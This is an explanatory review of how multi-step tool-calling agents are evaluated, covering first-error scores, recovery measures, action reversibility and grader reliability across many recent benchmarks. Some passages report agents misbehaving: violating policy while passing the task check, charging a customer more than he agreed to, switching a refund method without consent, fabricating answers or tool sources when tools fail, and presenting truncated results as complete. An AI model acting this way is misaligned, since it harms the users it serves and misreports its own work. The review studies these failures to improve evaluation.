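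Across more than 1,800 tasks in *NESTFUL*, GPT-4o matched the whole reference sequence 28% of the time but reached the right answer 60% of the time, so in at least 32% of the tasks it reached the right answer with a different sequence. When the number of worked examples in its instructions rose from one to three, DeepSeek-V3 went from matching 9% of sequences to 29%, and from 43% correct answers to 60%. Some of the improvement in matching probably came from learning how the reference sequences were written. These models are now old, but a newer model can still lose credit for choosing a different valid sequence.

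Checks on the final state can make the same mistake. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop software. In 16 of them (10.7%), the agent had actually done the task. Eight of those came from OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks whose checkers missed valid alternative solutions. The review covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often the same checkers pass bad runs.

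One remedy is to accept several paths. Kher and colleagues allow more than one correct tool at a few steps, but note that their tool-choice score still counts a valid reordering as wrong. *DetourBench* (2026) describes an earlier method, CORE, that compares each run with a set of hand-checked acceptable paths. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) generates the paths from the dependencies between tools. One of its tasks, making slides about popular films, has five acceptable paths of three or four calls. As the agent works, the grader discards each path that no longer matches, so the agent can depart from one path as long as it still follows another. A first-error score can use the same method by ending credit only when no acceptable path remains.

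The list of acceptable paths can be incomplete. The grader in *From Evidence to Action* (2026) accepts some variation in how agents gather information before acting, but an audit found four valid runs that it had rejected. Two retrieved the information in a different way, one got an equivalent fact from another tool, and one combined several replies to establish what it needed. After a repair that loosened the comparison, the grader accepted all four and still rejected 50 test cases with evidence that was out of date or about the wrong entity.

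For some work, nobody has yet defined which paths are equivalent. *GISAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on mapping and spatial analysis, leaves that problem to future research because independent steps can come in any order and some operations are interchangeable. It ranks agents by whether their output is correct, and reports how closely runs resemble the reference path only as a diagnostic. Agents produced correct output on 12% to 33% of the tasks, although they carried out 68% to 83% of the required operations.

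## How long a run stays valid and whether it recovers

The third objection to the first-error rule is that agents repair their mistakes. Run C recovers from a rejected call and completes the refund, but when scored by whole calls it gets 1/5, the same as run A, which sends the money to a stranger.

Rezaeian and colleagues designed measures that record the first failure and the eventual outcome separately. The measures depend on whether each call could run, so they don't require a reference path or a model judge.

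### When a call is executable

A call is *executable* if the agent has access to the tool, the arguments fit the schema, any preconditions hold in the current state, every value the call refers to exists and has the right type, and the test environment accepts the call. A program replays the agent's calls in order and stops at the first one that isn't executable. The agent can take any route, as long as each call is executable when the agent makes it.

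The first *k* calls of a run form an executable *prefix* only if all of them are executable, so after one call fails, no later repair can make the prefix executable again. For example, an agent that has to delete a contact first passes the contact's phone number where the tool expects a stored identifier. The call fits the schema because both are text, but the tool rejects it because no contact has that identifier. The agent then searches by phone number, gets the identifier and deletes the contact. Scored individually, the three calls get 0, 1 and 1. The three prefixes all score 0 because each contains the failed first call.

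### First-error depth and what follows from it

The *first-error depth*, *F*, is the position of the first call that isn't executable. In a run of *T* calls with no such call, *F* is *T* + 1. Four other measures build on it:

- The *survival curve* gives, for each depth *k*, the share of all runs that reach *k* calls with every call so far executable.
- The *fully executable share* is the share of runs in which *F* = *T* + 1.
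- The *normalised area* is the average over runs of (*F* − 1) / *T*.
- The *recovery rate* is the share of runs that end in success, counting only runs with a failed call.

The normalised area is a first-error score that uses executability as its test and divides by the number of calls the agent made. It gives these results for the refund runs:

| Run | Calls made | First-error depth | Normalised area | Final state |
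|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong customer | 5 | 6 | 5/5 = 1 | Fail |
| B: mistyped email | 5 | 6 | 5/5 = 1 | Fail |
| C: rejected call, then repair | 6 | 2 | 1/6 | Pass |

Runs A and B failed but get full marks, because their errors are silent and a measure of executability misses all silent errors. The successful run gets almost nothing. Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge that an executable run may still be wrong, unsafe or contrary to what the user wanted.

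The area is divided by the agent's own number of calls, so an agent that makes one valid call and stops also gets full marks. The survival curve avoids this problem because a run that ends early doesn't count as valid at later depths. But this means the curve falls when runs finish as well as when they contain errors. For the three refund runs, it is 3/3 at depth 1, 2/3 at depths 2 to 5, and 0 at depth 6, because runs A and B end after five calls. To separate the two causes, Rezaeian and colleagues also calculate the share still valid at depth *k* among only the runs with at least *k* calls.

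### How much success comes after a failed call

Every run is either fully executable or contains a failed call, so the overall success rate splits into two parts. Let *q* be the fully executable share, *s* the success rate among those runs, and *r* the recovery rate. Then:

success = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*

For the refund runs, *q* is 2/3, *s* is 0 and *r* is 1, which gives the correct success rate of 1/3. If *s* and *r* stay fixed, increasing *q* raises the success rate only when *s* is greater than *r*.

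One set of 200 runs shows how large the second part can be. The agent used the model Llama-4 Maverick and followed a plan that it had written in advance. Only 10 runs were fully executable, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 also succeeded, so *q* is 0.05, *s* is 1 and *r* is 138/190, or 0.726:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726 = 0.74

Of the 148 successful runs, 93% had at least one failed call. Only 53% of runs got through the first call without a failure, 23% through the first two and 5% through the first four. The normalised area was 0.15, although the agent completed three quarters of its tasks.

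### Four ways to set up the same model

That agent was one of four designs that Rezaeian and colleagues compared:

- **ReAct** is the standard loop, with no separate plan.
- **Prompt Planning** writes a plan first but doesn't have to follow it.
- **Plan-Conditioned ReAct** gets the plan as an explicit guide while it works.
- **Dual-Loop** adds a check before the first call. A second model looks for missing tools, bad arguments and steps in an impossible order, and the planner can submit up to five plans.

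The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4 Maverick. Stronger ones have since appeared, so the comparison between designs is more useful than the absolute scores. These are the results for two of the models on 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard:

| Model and design | Fully executable | Normalised area | Recovery rate (runs with a failed call) | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
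| GPT-5.4, ReAct | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.00 (61) | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, Prompt Planning | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.00 (44) | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4, Plan-Conditioned | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.88 (106) | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4, Dual-Loop | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.00 (12) | 0.94 |
| Llama-4 Maverick, ReAct | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.01 (126) | 0.27 |
| Llama-4 Maverick, Prompt Planning | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.00 (79) | 0.56 |
| Llama-4 Maverick, Plan-Conditioned | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.73 (190) | 0.74 |
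| Llama-4 Maverick, Dual-Loop | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.00 (25) | 0.79 |

With GPT-5.4, Dual-Loop and Plan-Conditioned ReAct both reached a success rate of 0.94. Dual-Loop rarely had a failed call, while Plan-Conditioned ReAct had one in more than half its runs and usually recovered. Outcome scoring rates them equally, but an operator who pays for each call, or whose tools make changes that are hard to undo, would have reason to prefer Dual-Loop.

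In the Llama-4 Maverick rows, a first-error score ranks the agent that completed fewer tasks higher. ReAct's area was four times that of Plan-Conditioned ReAct (0.62 against 0.15), but ReAct completed 27% of the tasks and Plan-Conditioned ReAct completed 74%.

The recovery rate isn't a fixed property of a model either. GPT-5.4 recovered in 88% of cases under one design and never under the other three. Following a plan can't fully explain the difference, since Dual-Loop also followed one and never recovered. But Dual-Loop's rate is based on only 12 runs, and runs that still go wrong after a check may be unusually hard. A recovery rate covers only the runs that went wrong, and those runs differ from one design to another.

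ToolSandbox tests agents with a simulated user and tools that change a stored state. On 200 of its tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded more often with Plan-Conditioned ReAct (0.69) than with Dual-Loop (0.63), even though only 48% of the Plan-Conditioned ReAct runs were fully executable, compared with 94% of the Dual-Loop runs.

### No consistent gain in customer service

The third test used all 164 airline and retail tasks in the main task set of τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench. Each cell gives the fully executable share, then final success:

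| Model | ReAct | Prompt Planning | Plan-Conditioned | Dual-Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 / 0.43 | 0.94 / 0.46 | 0.93 / 0.51 | 0.93 / 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 / 0.46 | 0.82 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.81 / 0.45 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.52 / 0.18 | 0.55 / 0.18 | 0.60 / 0.18 | 0.51 / 0.14 |

On these tasks, checking plans in advance brought no consistent gain on either measure. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a conversation with a customer can make an advance plan out of date, but they didn't test that explanation. In a separate comparison, they gave GPT-5.4 identical starting plans and varied the checking. Up to five rounds of checks by GPT-5.4 changed the fully executable share by 0.006, well within the margin of error, and added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task.

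The GPT-5.4 row also shows that executability can miss many failures. With ReAct, 155 of the 164 runs had no failed call, but only about 44% of those 155 succeeded. Most of the failed runs on these tasks were like runs A and B, with no rejected call.

### Three meanings of "recovery"

Rezaeian and colleagues count a recovery when an agent succeeds at the whole task after a failed call. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of scientific tool use, instead measures the chance of a correct action immediately after a mistake. For Claude Sonnet 4, this was 57% at steps 6 and 7, 9% at steps 8 and 9, and 63% at steps 10 to 12. An agent can do well on this measure and still fail the task by making another mistake later.

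*LiveClawBench* (2026) measures recovery as the share of calls after an error in which the agent changed the arguments or switched tools. Run C gets full marks because its agent corrected the id. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by what the agent should do next. After a temporary fault, such as a busy server, the agent should repeat the same call if that is safe, but *LiveClawBench*'s measure gives no credit for doing so. If the error message names a bad value, the agent should correct the value. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response.

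In tests of open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, Woo and colleagues also found that recovery depends on where the error message appears. When a temporary error stayed in the tool reply, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and described the error in a note attached to the user's message, those five almost always responded correctly. A recovery rate therefore partly measures the software around the model.

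### What agents do after going wrong

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, looked at where failed runs break down. Their 327 retail tasks require an agent to search for what it needs among 1,665 tools, within 100 turns. They call a tool call a *progress call* if it produces a new value that at least one valid path to the answer requires. Failed runs fall into four groups:

- **No Traction:** the agent never makes a progress call.
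- **Irrecoverable Drift:** it makes some progress, then makes a call that doesn't help, and never makes progress again.
- **Weak Recovery:** it gets back to making progress after an unhelpful call but still fails.
- **Format Error:** it writes a call or a search request in an invalid form.

Irrecoverable Drift accounted for 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Weak Recovery made up only 3.0% of failures across the four models analyzed. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover from drift. However, they sorted only failed runs, and an agent that drifted and then recovered fully would be among the successes. Partial recovery is therefore rare in failed runs, but we can't tell from these figures how often agents recover from drift overall.

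The evidence on the cause is stronger. In 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent had already found at least one tool that would have moved it forward. It tended to pick tools from its most recent searches and ignore useful ones from earlier. The models' failed runs also ended in different ways. GPT-5.4 ended 77% of its failures by stating that it couldn't find the answer, although its instructions said every task was solvable. Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong value in 82% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without result in 91% of its own. A wrong value is the worst of these outcomes for a user who can't check it.

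In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) added tool faults such as timeouts, renamed fields and conflicting sources to 1,106 tasks, keeping each task solvable. The best of the 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3%, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. After the first failed call, every model most often tried the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of runs. More frequent retrying was not associated with higher accuracy.

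Tian and colleagues sort the failed runs into four behaviours. In *ineffective continuation* (48.6% of failed runs), the agent keeps calling tools intensively but never recovers. In *early abandonment* (26.7%), it stops soon or gives an invalid answer. In the rest, the agent either uses too few of the necessary tools or uses them but draws the wrong answer from the results. The exact shares depend on the cut-offs for "intensively", which are the median numbers of calls, and a different cut-off would move runs from one group to another.

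To test whether these agents lacked time or understanding, Tian and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment on 200 of the tasks, giving five models a second chance after each failure. Ten extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Many of the agents could evidently fix the problem once they knew what it was.

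### Faults with and without an error message

An agent can only diagnose a fault it has noticed. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted one fault into each of several hundred runs per fault type, using six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Three fault types were "loud", meaning the tool returned an error (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter). The "quiet" fault changed the value in a successful reply, for example by shifting a number by 20% to 60%.

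The agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of runs with a loud fault and 58.8% of runs with a quiet one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs with no fault, so the 58.8% includes some false alarms. Adding an instruction to check every result made no difference in the one pair of models that received it.

Kraishan measured recovery by checking whether a run with a fault ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. The baseline is 63.3%, the rate at which two fault-free runs matched. A missing tool lowered the rate to 39.9%. With the other three faults it was about 60%, within the normal variation between runs. Quiet faults look harmless by this measure partly because they changed only what the agent read. An agent could leave the database in the right state and still tell the user the wrong number.

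Agents that noticed a fault ended in the expected state about as often as agents that didn't (55.6% of runs versus 55.7%), but the two groups faced different mixes of faults. Among runs with the same type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, though this association weakened once Kraishan also accounted for which model was used.

Quiet faults do more damage when the agent uses the wrong value in another call. When Liu and colleagues replaced useful tools with ones that silently returned bad values, agents passed those values to later calls in 42% of cases. They never did so when the tool returned an explicit error message.

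Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found the same pattern in final answers. They tested four models in 2,100 runs with planned faults in files, databases and web services. The agents reached the correct answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model, sometimes through a workaround. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. When a tool denied access, 15.3% did, and in most of the other runs the agent said that it couldn't get the data. When faults persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times gave a false answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. On this evidence, a run with many rejected calls may be less likely to end in a false answer than a run with none.

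### When a repair deserves full credit

There is a strong case for giving Run C full credit, because its rejected lookup changed nothing and the repair took one extra call. A grader who cares about speed can deduct points for that call, but has no reason to withhold credit for the four correct calls that follow it.

Run A was also easy to repair until call 4, the first that changed any records. After that, noticing the mistake was no longer enough to repair the run. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent holds, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which can only partly be rolled back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) likewise notes that correcting an agent's beliefs doesn't undo what its earlier actions changed.

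Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action according to how far someone can undo them. The examples here apply their classes to the shop:

| Class | What recovery requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing, because the state didn't change | Listing a customer's orders |
| R1: restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Overwriting a phone number, with the old one on record |
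| R2: compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Refunding too little, then paying the difference |
| R3: hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Paying a stranger, who must agree to return the money |
| R4: irreversible | Not possible | Emailing a customer's details to the wrong person |

Papers disagree about which actions can be reversed. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification as something an agent can compensate for with a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended message to an outsider as irreversible, because the person may already have read it. *CoAgent* (2026) lists both external email and payments as impossible to reverse. The labels are uncertain even when the definitions are fixed. One of the two developers of the five-class scheme rated 148 tools with help from an AI system, and the ratings matched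 the scheme's draft labels for only 75 of them.

A grader could still use the classes to decide when credit resumes after an error. If the wrong call was R0, or if it was R1 and the agent restored the earlier state, the steps after the repair would count in full. After an R2 error, credit would resume with a deduction for the cost. After an R3 or R4 error, it would not resume. Run C would then score 5/6 by whole calls, losing credit only for the rejected call.

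Suppose that in **run E** the agent makes the same five calls as in run A, sees the stranger's name on the receipt, persuades the stranger to return the money and refunds the right customer. With no credit after the first error, run E would keep credit only for call 1. The normalised area ranks runs C and E in the opposite order. Run E scores 1 because every call was executable, while run C scores 1/6. The recovery rate excludes run E because no tool rejected a call. A final-state check that looked only at who has the money would pass both runs.

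An attempted repair can also be a mistake. For example, `issue_refund` might pay the customer but its reply times out. Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout doesn't show that the action failed, and repeating a payment may duplicate it. The first call was correct, and an identical second call would run without an error but pay the customer twice. Under a rule that stops credit at the first failed call, the agent would lose credit because of the timeout, and the second payment would go undetected. The agent should check whether the refund went through before trying again.

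Undoing an action carries a similar risk. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool create a database table, added a row to it as another user might, and then undid the agent's change by deleting the table, which also deleted the new row. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a check against that state would have passed the repair.

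## What step scores show that final answers hide

When step scores and outcome scores disagree, the fault may lie with the agent, a tool or one of the graders. The combination of verdicts narrows down the possibilities:

| Final result | Calls | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | At least one fails | The agent broke a rule, repaired a mistake, or took a valid route that the reference path leaves out |
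| Fail | All pass | The agent ignored a reply, or a tool returned a bad one |
| Fail | At least one fails | The failed check may be a symptom of an earlier fault |
| Pass | All pass | The agent may still have misled the user |

### Right result, broken rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term *corrupt success* for a run that passes the test's outcome check although the agent violated a requirement along the way. They check six requirements:

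- The agent's actions follow the policy.
- Its statements about the policy are accurate.
- Its claims about what it has done match its calls.
- It reports data from tool replies accurately.
- It respects the customer's stated wishes.
- It answers every direct question or explains why it can't.

Each of the six requirements scores 0 or 1 for the whole run, and the stricter success score multiplies these six scores by the original verdict. This works like the all-or-nothing score, except that it covers the agent's messages as well as its calls.

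The team ran three models, now about a year old, four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench. GPT-5 then judged the transcripts:

| Task set and model | Original success | Success with no violation | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
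| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the original score but lower on the stricter one. Consistency also dropped: GPT-5 completed 58% of retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% on all four without a violation.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt and confirmed 124. They checked only flagged runs, so the result doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The shares also count every violation equally, so they don't measure how often agents do serious harm. One run counts as corrupt because the agent said that a basic economy ticket can't be modified and left out an exception for cabin upgrades. In another, a customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade and the agent charged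 him $209.

A grader that looks only at calls would also miss the overcharge, because the three calls that changed the customer's booking all had the expected arguments. The agent's mistake was to invent a price beforehand, which the first-error rule would catch only if the grader also scored messages as steps. Inaccurate or unsupported statements about policy or data made up 95 of the 178 violations recorded in the flagged airline runs.

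Sometimes the rule lowers the score for the wrong reason. In two of Kimi-K2-Thinking's runs, a customer asked for a refund to a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, and the agent switched to a gift card without asking. A first-error score based on whether calls succeed would stop giving credit at the rejected call, before the agent made the unauthorized switch. An agent that asked the customer before using the gift card would get the same score.

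Another of Kimi-K2-Thinking's runs shows a similar problem with look-ups. A customer wanted to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia but didn't have the reservation number. The agent opened three of his five reservations, mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the right one, and described that trip when it transferred him to a human agent. The run passed because the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged. If the reference path goes straight to the right reservation, the first-error rule marks the agent wrong at the first reservation it opened. But opening reservations one by one was a sensible way to search, and the real mistake came later, when the agent picked the wrong trip.

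A developer can use the type of violation to choose a safeguard. For the overcharge, the payment tool could refuse any amount above the one the customer approved. False statements about policy need a different safeguard, such as checking each message against the policy text before sending it. Statements about policy or data made up 65% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations in the flagged airline runs but 35% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's violations more often involved forbidden actions or actions the agent promised and didn't carry out.

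### Right call, ignored reply

Many tests can't show whether an agent used a tool's reply, because the model may be able to answer without it. If a tool returns a company's founding date and the model can produce the same date from its training, the final answer is correct whether or not the model used the reply.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) avoids this by making the tools return values that contradict what a model would probably remember. For example, a tool might give a share price of $247.83 when the model's training data suggests about $180. An answer of $180 then shows that the model didn't use the tool's value. The instructions for the finance tasks state that this value is correct even if it seems surprising.

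The test has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them the model needs one tool call, and in the other 250 it should answer directly. A program and two model judges label each response, and the majority decides. When a tool is needed, the possible labels are correct use, a skipped call, an ignored result and an invented detail. These are the results for six of the 19 models, in per cent:

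| Model | Correct use | Skipped call | Ignored result | Invented detail | Unneeded call (250 direct questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

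For all of the 19 models except Llama-3.1-8B, skipped calls outnumbered ignored results and invented details combined. When Llama-3.1-8B called the tool, it misused the reply about 40% of the time, compared with about 2% for Grok-4.3. Ignoring a reply therefore seems to be a serious problem for some models and a minor one for most, at least in tasks with a single call.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B used tools correctly about equally often, but they need different fixes. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool for 78% of the questions it should have answered directly, while Qwen2.5-7B never did. A developer might tell Llama more clearly when to answer without a tool, and tell Qwen more clearly when a tool is required. To catch answers that ignore a tool's result, a program could check that the final answer contains the returned value before the user sees it.

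A final answer can also make it look as if the agent used a tool when it didn't. Two more models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid tool calls on the tasks that needed them, but in several cases they gave a plausible value and named a tool as the source. Soni left both out of the main ranking, partly because the software that reads mistral-7b's calls may have been at fault.

In these tasks, the first-error rule catches a skipped call but misses an ignored reply, because the agent makes only one call and that call is correct. In a longer run, ignoring the reply might lead to a wrong argument in the next call, as misreading the reply does in run A.

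### Failures that begin before the failed check

If an agent picks the wrong tool, its arguments will often look wrong too. A report that lists only "wrong arguments" would send a developer to the wrong place. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tried to separate such symptoms from their sources by disturbing one part of a tool call at a time. They tested seven models on tasks with a single call, using 16 local tools with fixed outputs, and collected 15,456 results:

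| What they disturbed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| Feedback on execution, such as timeouts and partial results | 68.8% |
| The content of the tool's reply | 45.5% |

Models that almost always succeeded under normal conditions failed more than half the time when the reply was damaged. Some of those tasks may have been impossible. In the hardest group, where the reply was missing information, a human annotator could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 mild cases but only 7 of 20 severe ones.

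A program assigned each failure to a source. It first identified the visible error by running checks in a fixed order, such as whether the tool was right and whether the arguments matched. It then compared this error with the problems the disturbance could cause and traced it back to the earliest stage that fitted. For example, if a confusing tool name led the model to the wrong tool, the program assigned the failure to the choice of tool, even if the visible error was a wrong argument. The visible error differed from the assigned source in 35% of failures when tool names and descriptions were disturbed, but in only 0.3% when replies were damaged.

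To test these assignments, Zheng and colleagues took 98 failures and checked whether correcting the output at the blamed stage would have rescued the task. It would have done so in 71 cases, or 72.4%:

| Type of failure | Rescued |
|---|---|
| Only one check failed | 48 of 48 |
| An early error caused later ones | 23 of 28 |
| Several independent errors | 0 of 22 |

The overall figure overstates how well the method works because it includes tasks where only one check failed, so correcting that check was bound to rescue the task. Only the 28 cases with knock-on errors test whether the program can find the source of a failure, and it succeeded in 82% of them. Correcting a single check could not rescue any of the failures with disturbed execution feedback, because the model had to make several separate judgments about what had happened.

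The first-error rule would often find the same source if the grader applied it to the checks within a call, since the grader checks the tool before the arguments. However, it would report only one error in each of the 22 cases with several, and the task would still fail after a developer fixed that one. The rule also can't identify a source outside the agent's output. It can record that the agent chose the wrong tool, but not that two tools had nearly identical descriptions.

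Two small experiments with GPT-5.4-mini show why the source of an error matters. When user requests were disturbed, many failures looked like argument errors but came from choosing the wrong tool. Instructions to reason carefully about arguments didn't help, and the model completed 21 of 30 tasks both before and after. When tool names were disturbed, adding a clear alternative name beside each altered one raised the number of successful tasks from 21 to all 30. This fix largely reversed the disturbance, so the result confirms the source of the problem but doesn't show how easy it would be to fix in a real system.

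### Faults inside the tools

Some faults lie outside the agent. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, examined 15 biological and medical databases available to agents through a platform called ToolUniverse. They looked for "silent failures", where a call seemed to succeed but the reply was incomplete, altered or ambiguous, and nothing warned the agent or the user. Unlike the silent errors described earlier, these can occur even when the agent's call is correct.

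Each of these databases has an API, the interface that other programs use, and ToolUniverse adds a *wrapper*, code that presents the API to the agent as a tool. Information can be lost in either the API or the wrapper. For example, the BiGG Models website gives the organism for a metabolic model called iRC1080, but the API returns an empty value for the organism. The AMPSphere website lists the probability that a peptide kills microbes, but its API leaves that field out.

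The audit confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. Of these failures, 52 came from the API and 25 from the wrapper. The most common problem was missing data or fields, followed by faults in searching, filtering or ranking. These numbers don't measure how often such failures happen in normal use, because the team wrote the test cases to target faults it suspected after comparing documentation, websites and code.

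The agent can make the problem worse by presenting a partial reply as a complete one. In an example from Singh and colleagues, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent calls them "the records". They observed that the agent usually told the user about obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often didn't mention that results might be cut off.

If a tool leaves out records without returning an error, the first-error rule would not detect the problem as long as the agent chose the right tool and gave the right arguments. Outcome scoring could also fail to detect it, because the answer key would lack the same records if the test's author got the expected answer by running the same tool. If the author used the database's website instead, the agent would fail the test for leaving out information that it never received.

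Neither score would give the developer a reason to check the tool. Developers can find such faults by comparing a sample of the tool's replies with the original database. The wrapper could also report how many records matched and how many it returned, so that the agent has some sign when the list is incomplete.

### Right answer by an unlisted route

A low step score can also result from a fault in the grader. In *Biomedical systems biology workflow orchestration and execution with PoSyMed*, Süwer, Chervontseva and colleagues (2026) describe a platform on which an agent helps researchers choose and run analysis software. They tested it with 120 questions and four small open models, scoring both the final answer and how closely the agent followed an expected sequence of steps.

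All four models scored high on their answers, but their scores for following the sequence of steps were lower and varied more. Agents often skipped a step, such as fetching a file, analysing it or looking up the available tools, and still gave a suitable answer. When Süwer and colleagues rescored the sequences, accepting reasonable omissions if the final answer was correct, the scores rose considerably. Agents still had to finalise the answer and, where the question called for it, ask the user for clarification.

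The first-error rule would exaggerate these omissions. One question asks which tool to look at first for clustering the data in an uploaded file, `iris.csv`. The expected steps are to fetch the file, analyse it, look up the tools and finalise the answer. An agent that skips only the first step completes the other three, but it scores 0/4 if the grader compares the two sequences position by position, because the first step doesn't match.

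The rise in scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because the relaxed score allows an omitted step only when the answer is correct and so was bound to agree more closely with the answer score. It also can't show whether the step was unnecessary or the agent was lucky. The iris data set is a standard teaching example, and a model may be able to describe it from memory without opening the file. Soni would count the same behaviour as a failure if the question needed a value from a tool. Whether it leads to a wrong answer depends on whether the file matches the version the model memorized.

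Outcome graders can also reject valid routes. In one of the airline runs that Cao and colleagues studied, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, but the policy didn't allow it. GPT-5 refused and offered to book a new flight, which the policy did allow. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. The run passed only because the test required the database to stay unchanged, and a legitimate booking would have made it fail. *WebArena Verified* fixed such problems in a test with 812 web tasks and reduced the number of correct runs marked as failures by about 11% for one agent.

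When a correct answer comes with a low step score, a developer therefore needs to check whether the missing step mattered. The developer could do this by repeating the task with altered data. In the iris example, this could mean keeping the file name but replacing the contents with data that need a different analysis. If an agent that skips reading the file still recommends a tool suited to the original data, the step was necessary and the low score was deserved. If the recommendation is right for every version of the file, the step should be optional in the reference path.

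## Who decides that a step was wrong: programs, people and model judges

A grader's mistakes cost more under the first-error rule than under a plain average. Suppose an agent makes 20 correct calls, and the grader wrongly rejects each one with a probability of 5%. The plain average loses only the rejected calls, so its expected value is 0.95. The first-error score also loses every call after the first rejection. Putting 0.95 into the expected-score formula in place of the agent's accuracy gives:

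0.95 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) / (20 × 0.05) = 0.61

A perfect grader would give the same score to an agent that gets 5% of its calls wrong. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) describes the same compounding in search programs, where the chance that a checker never rejects the right path over *m* checks is (1 − false rejection rate)*ᵐ*.

A grader that misses an error can distort the score even more. If an agent's only mistake is at call 2 of 20, its first-error score should be 1/20, but the grader gives it 20/20. The same miss changes the plain average only from 19/20 to 20/20.

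The 0.61 figure depends on the grader's mistakes being independent. If they all fell on 5% of tasks, where the grader rejected everything, a perfect agent would score 0.95 under both rules. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that models write to check agents' work, found that 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections came from programs that rejected every attempt at their task, good or bad. But those programs give one verdict per attempt, and a grader that judges every step may make more scattered mistakes.

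### How people label steps

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. Five models each attempted the same 200 tasks, 50 from each of four tests: HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages), GAIA (web research), the Berkeley leaderboard and τ²-bench. A step is one message from the agent, which may contain a call, several calls or only text. Each step has one of three labels:

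- **Correct (+1):** the step is right and clearly advances the task. Noticing and correcting an earlier mistake counts.
- **Neutral (0):** the step is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be unavailable.
- **Wrong (−1):** the step misreads a reply, invents evidence, breaks a policy or repeats a failed action without a real change.

Later steps that depend on an error also get −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to a subtask that doesn't depend on it. This makes the rule more lenient than the first-error rule. The annotators are in effect tracing a dependency graph by eye.

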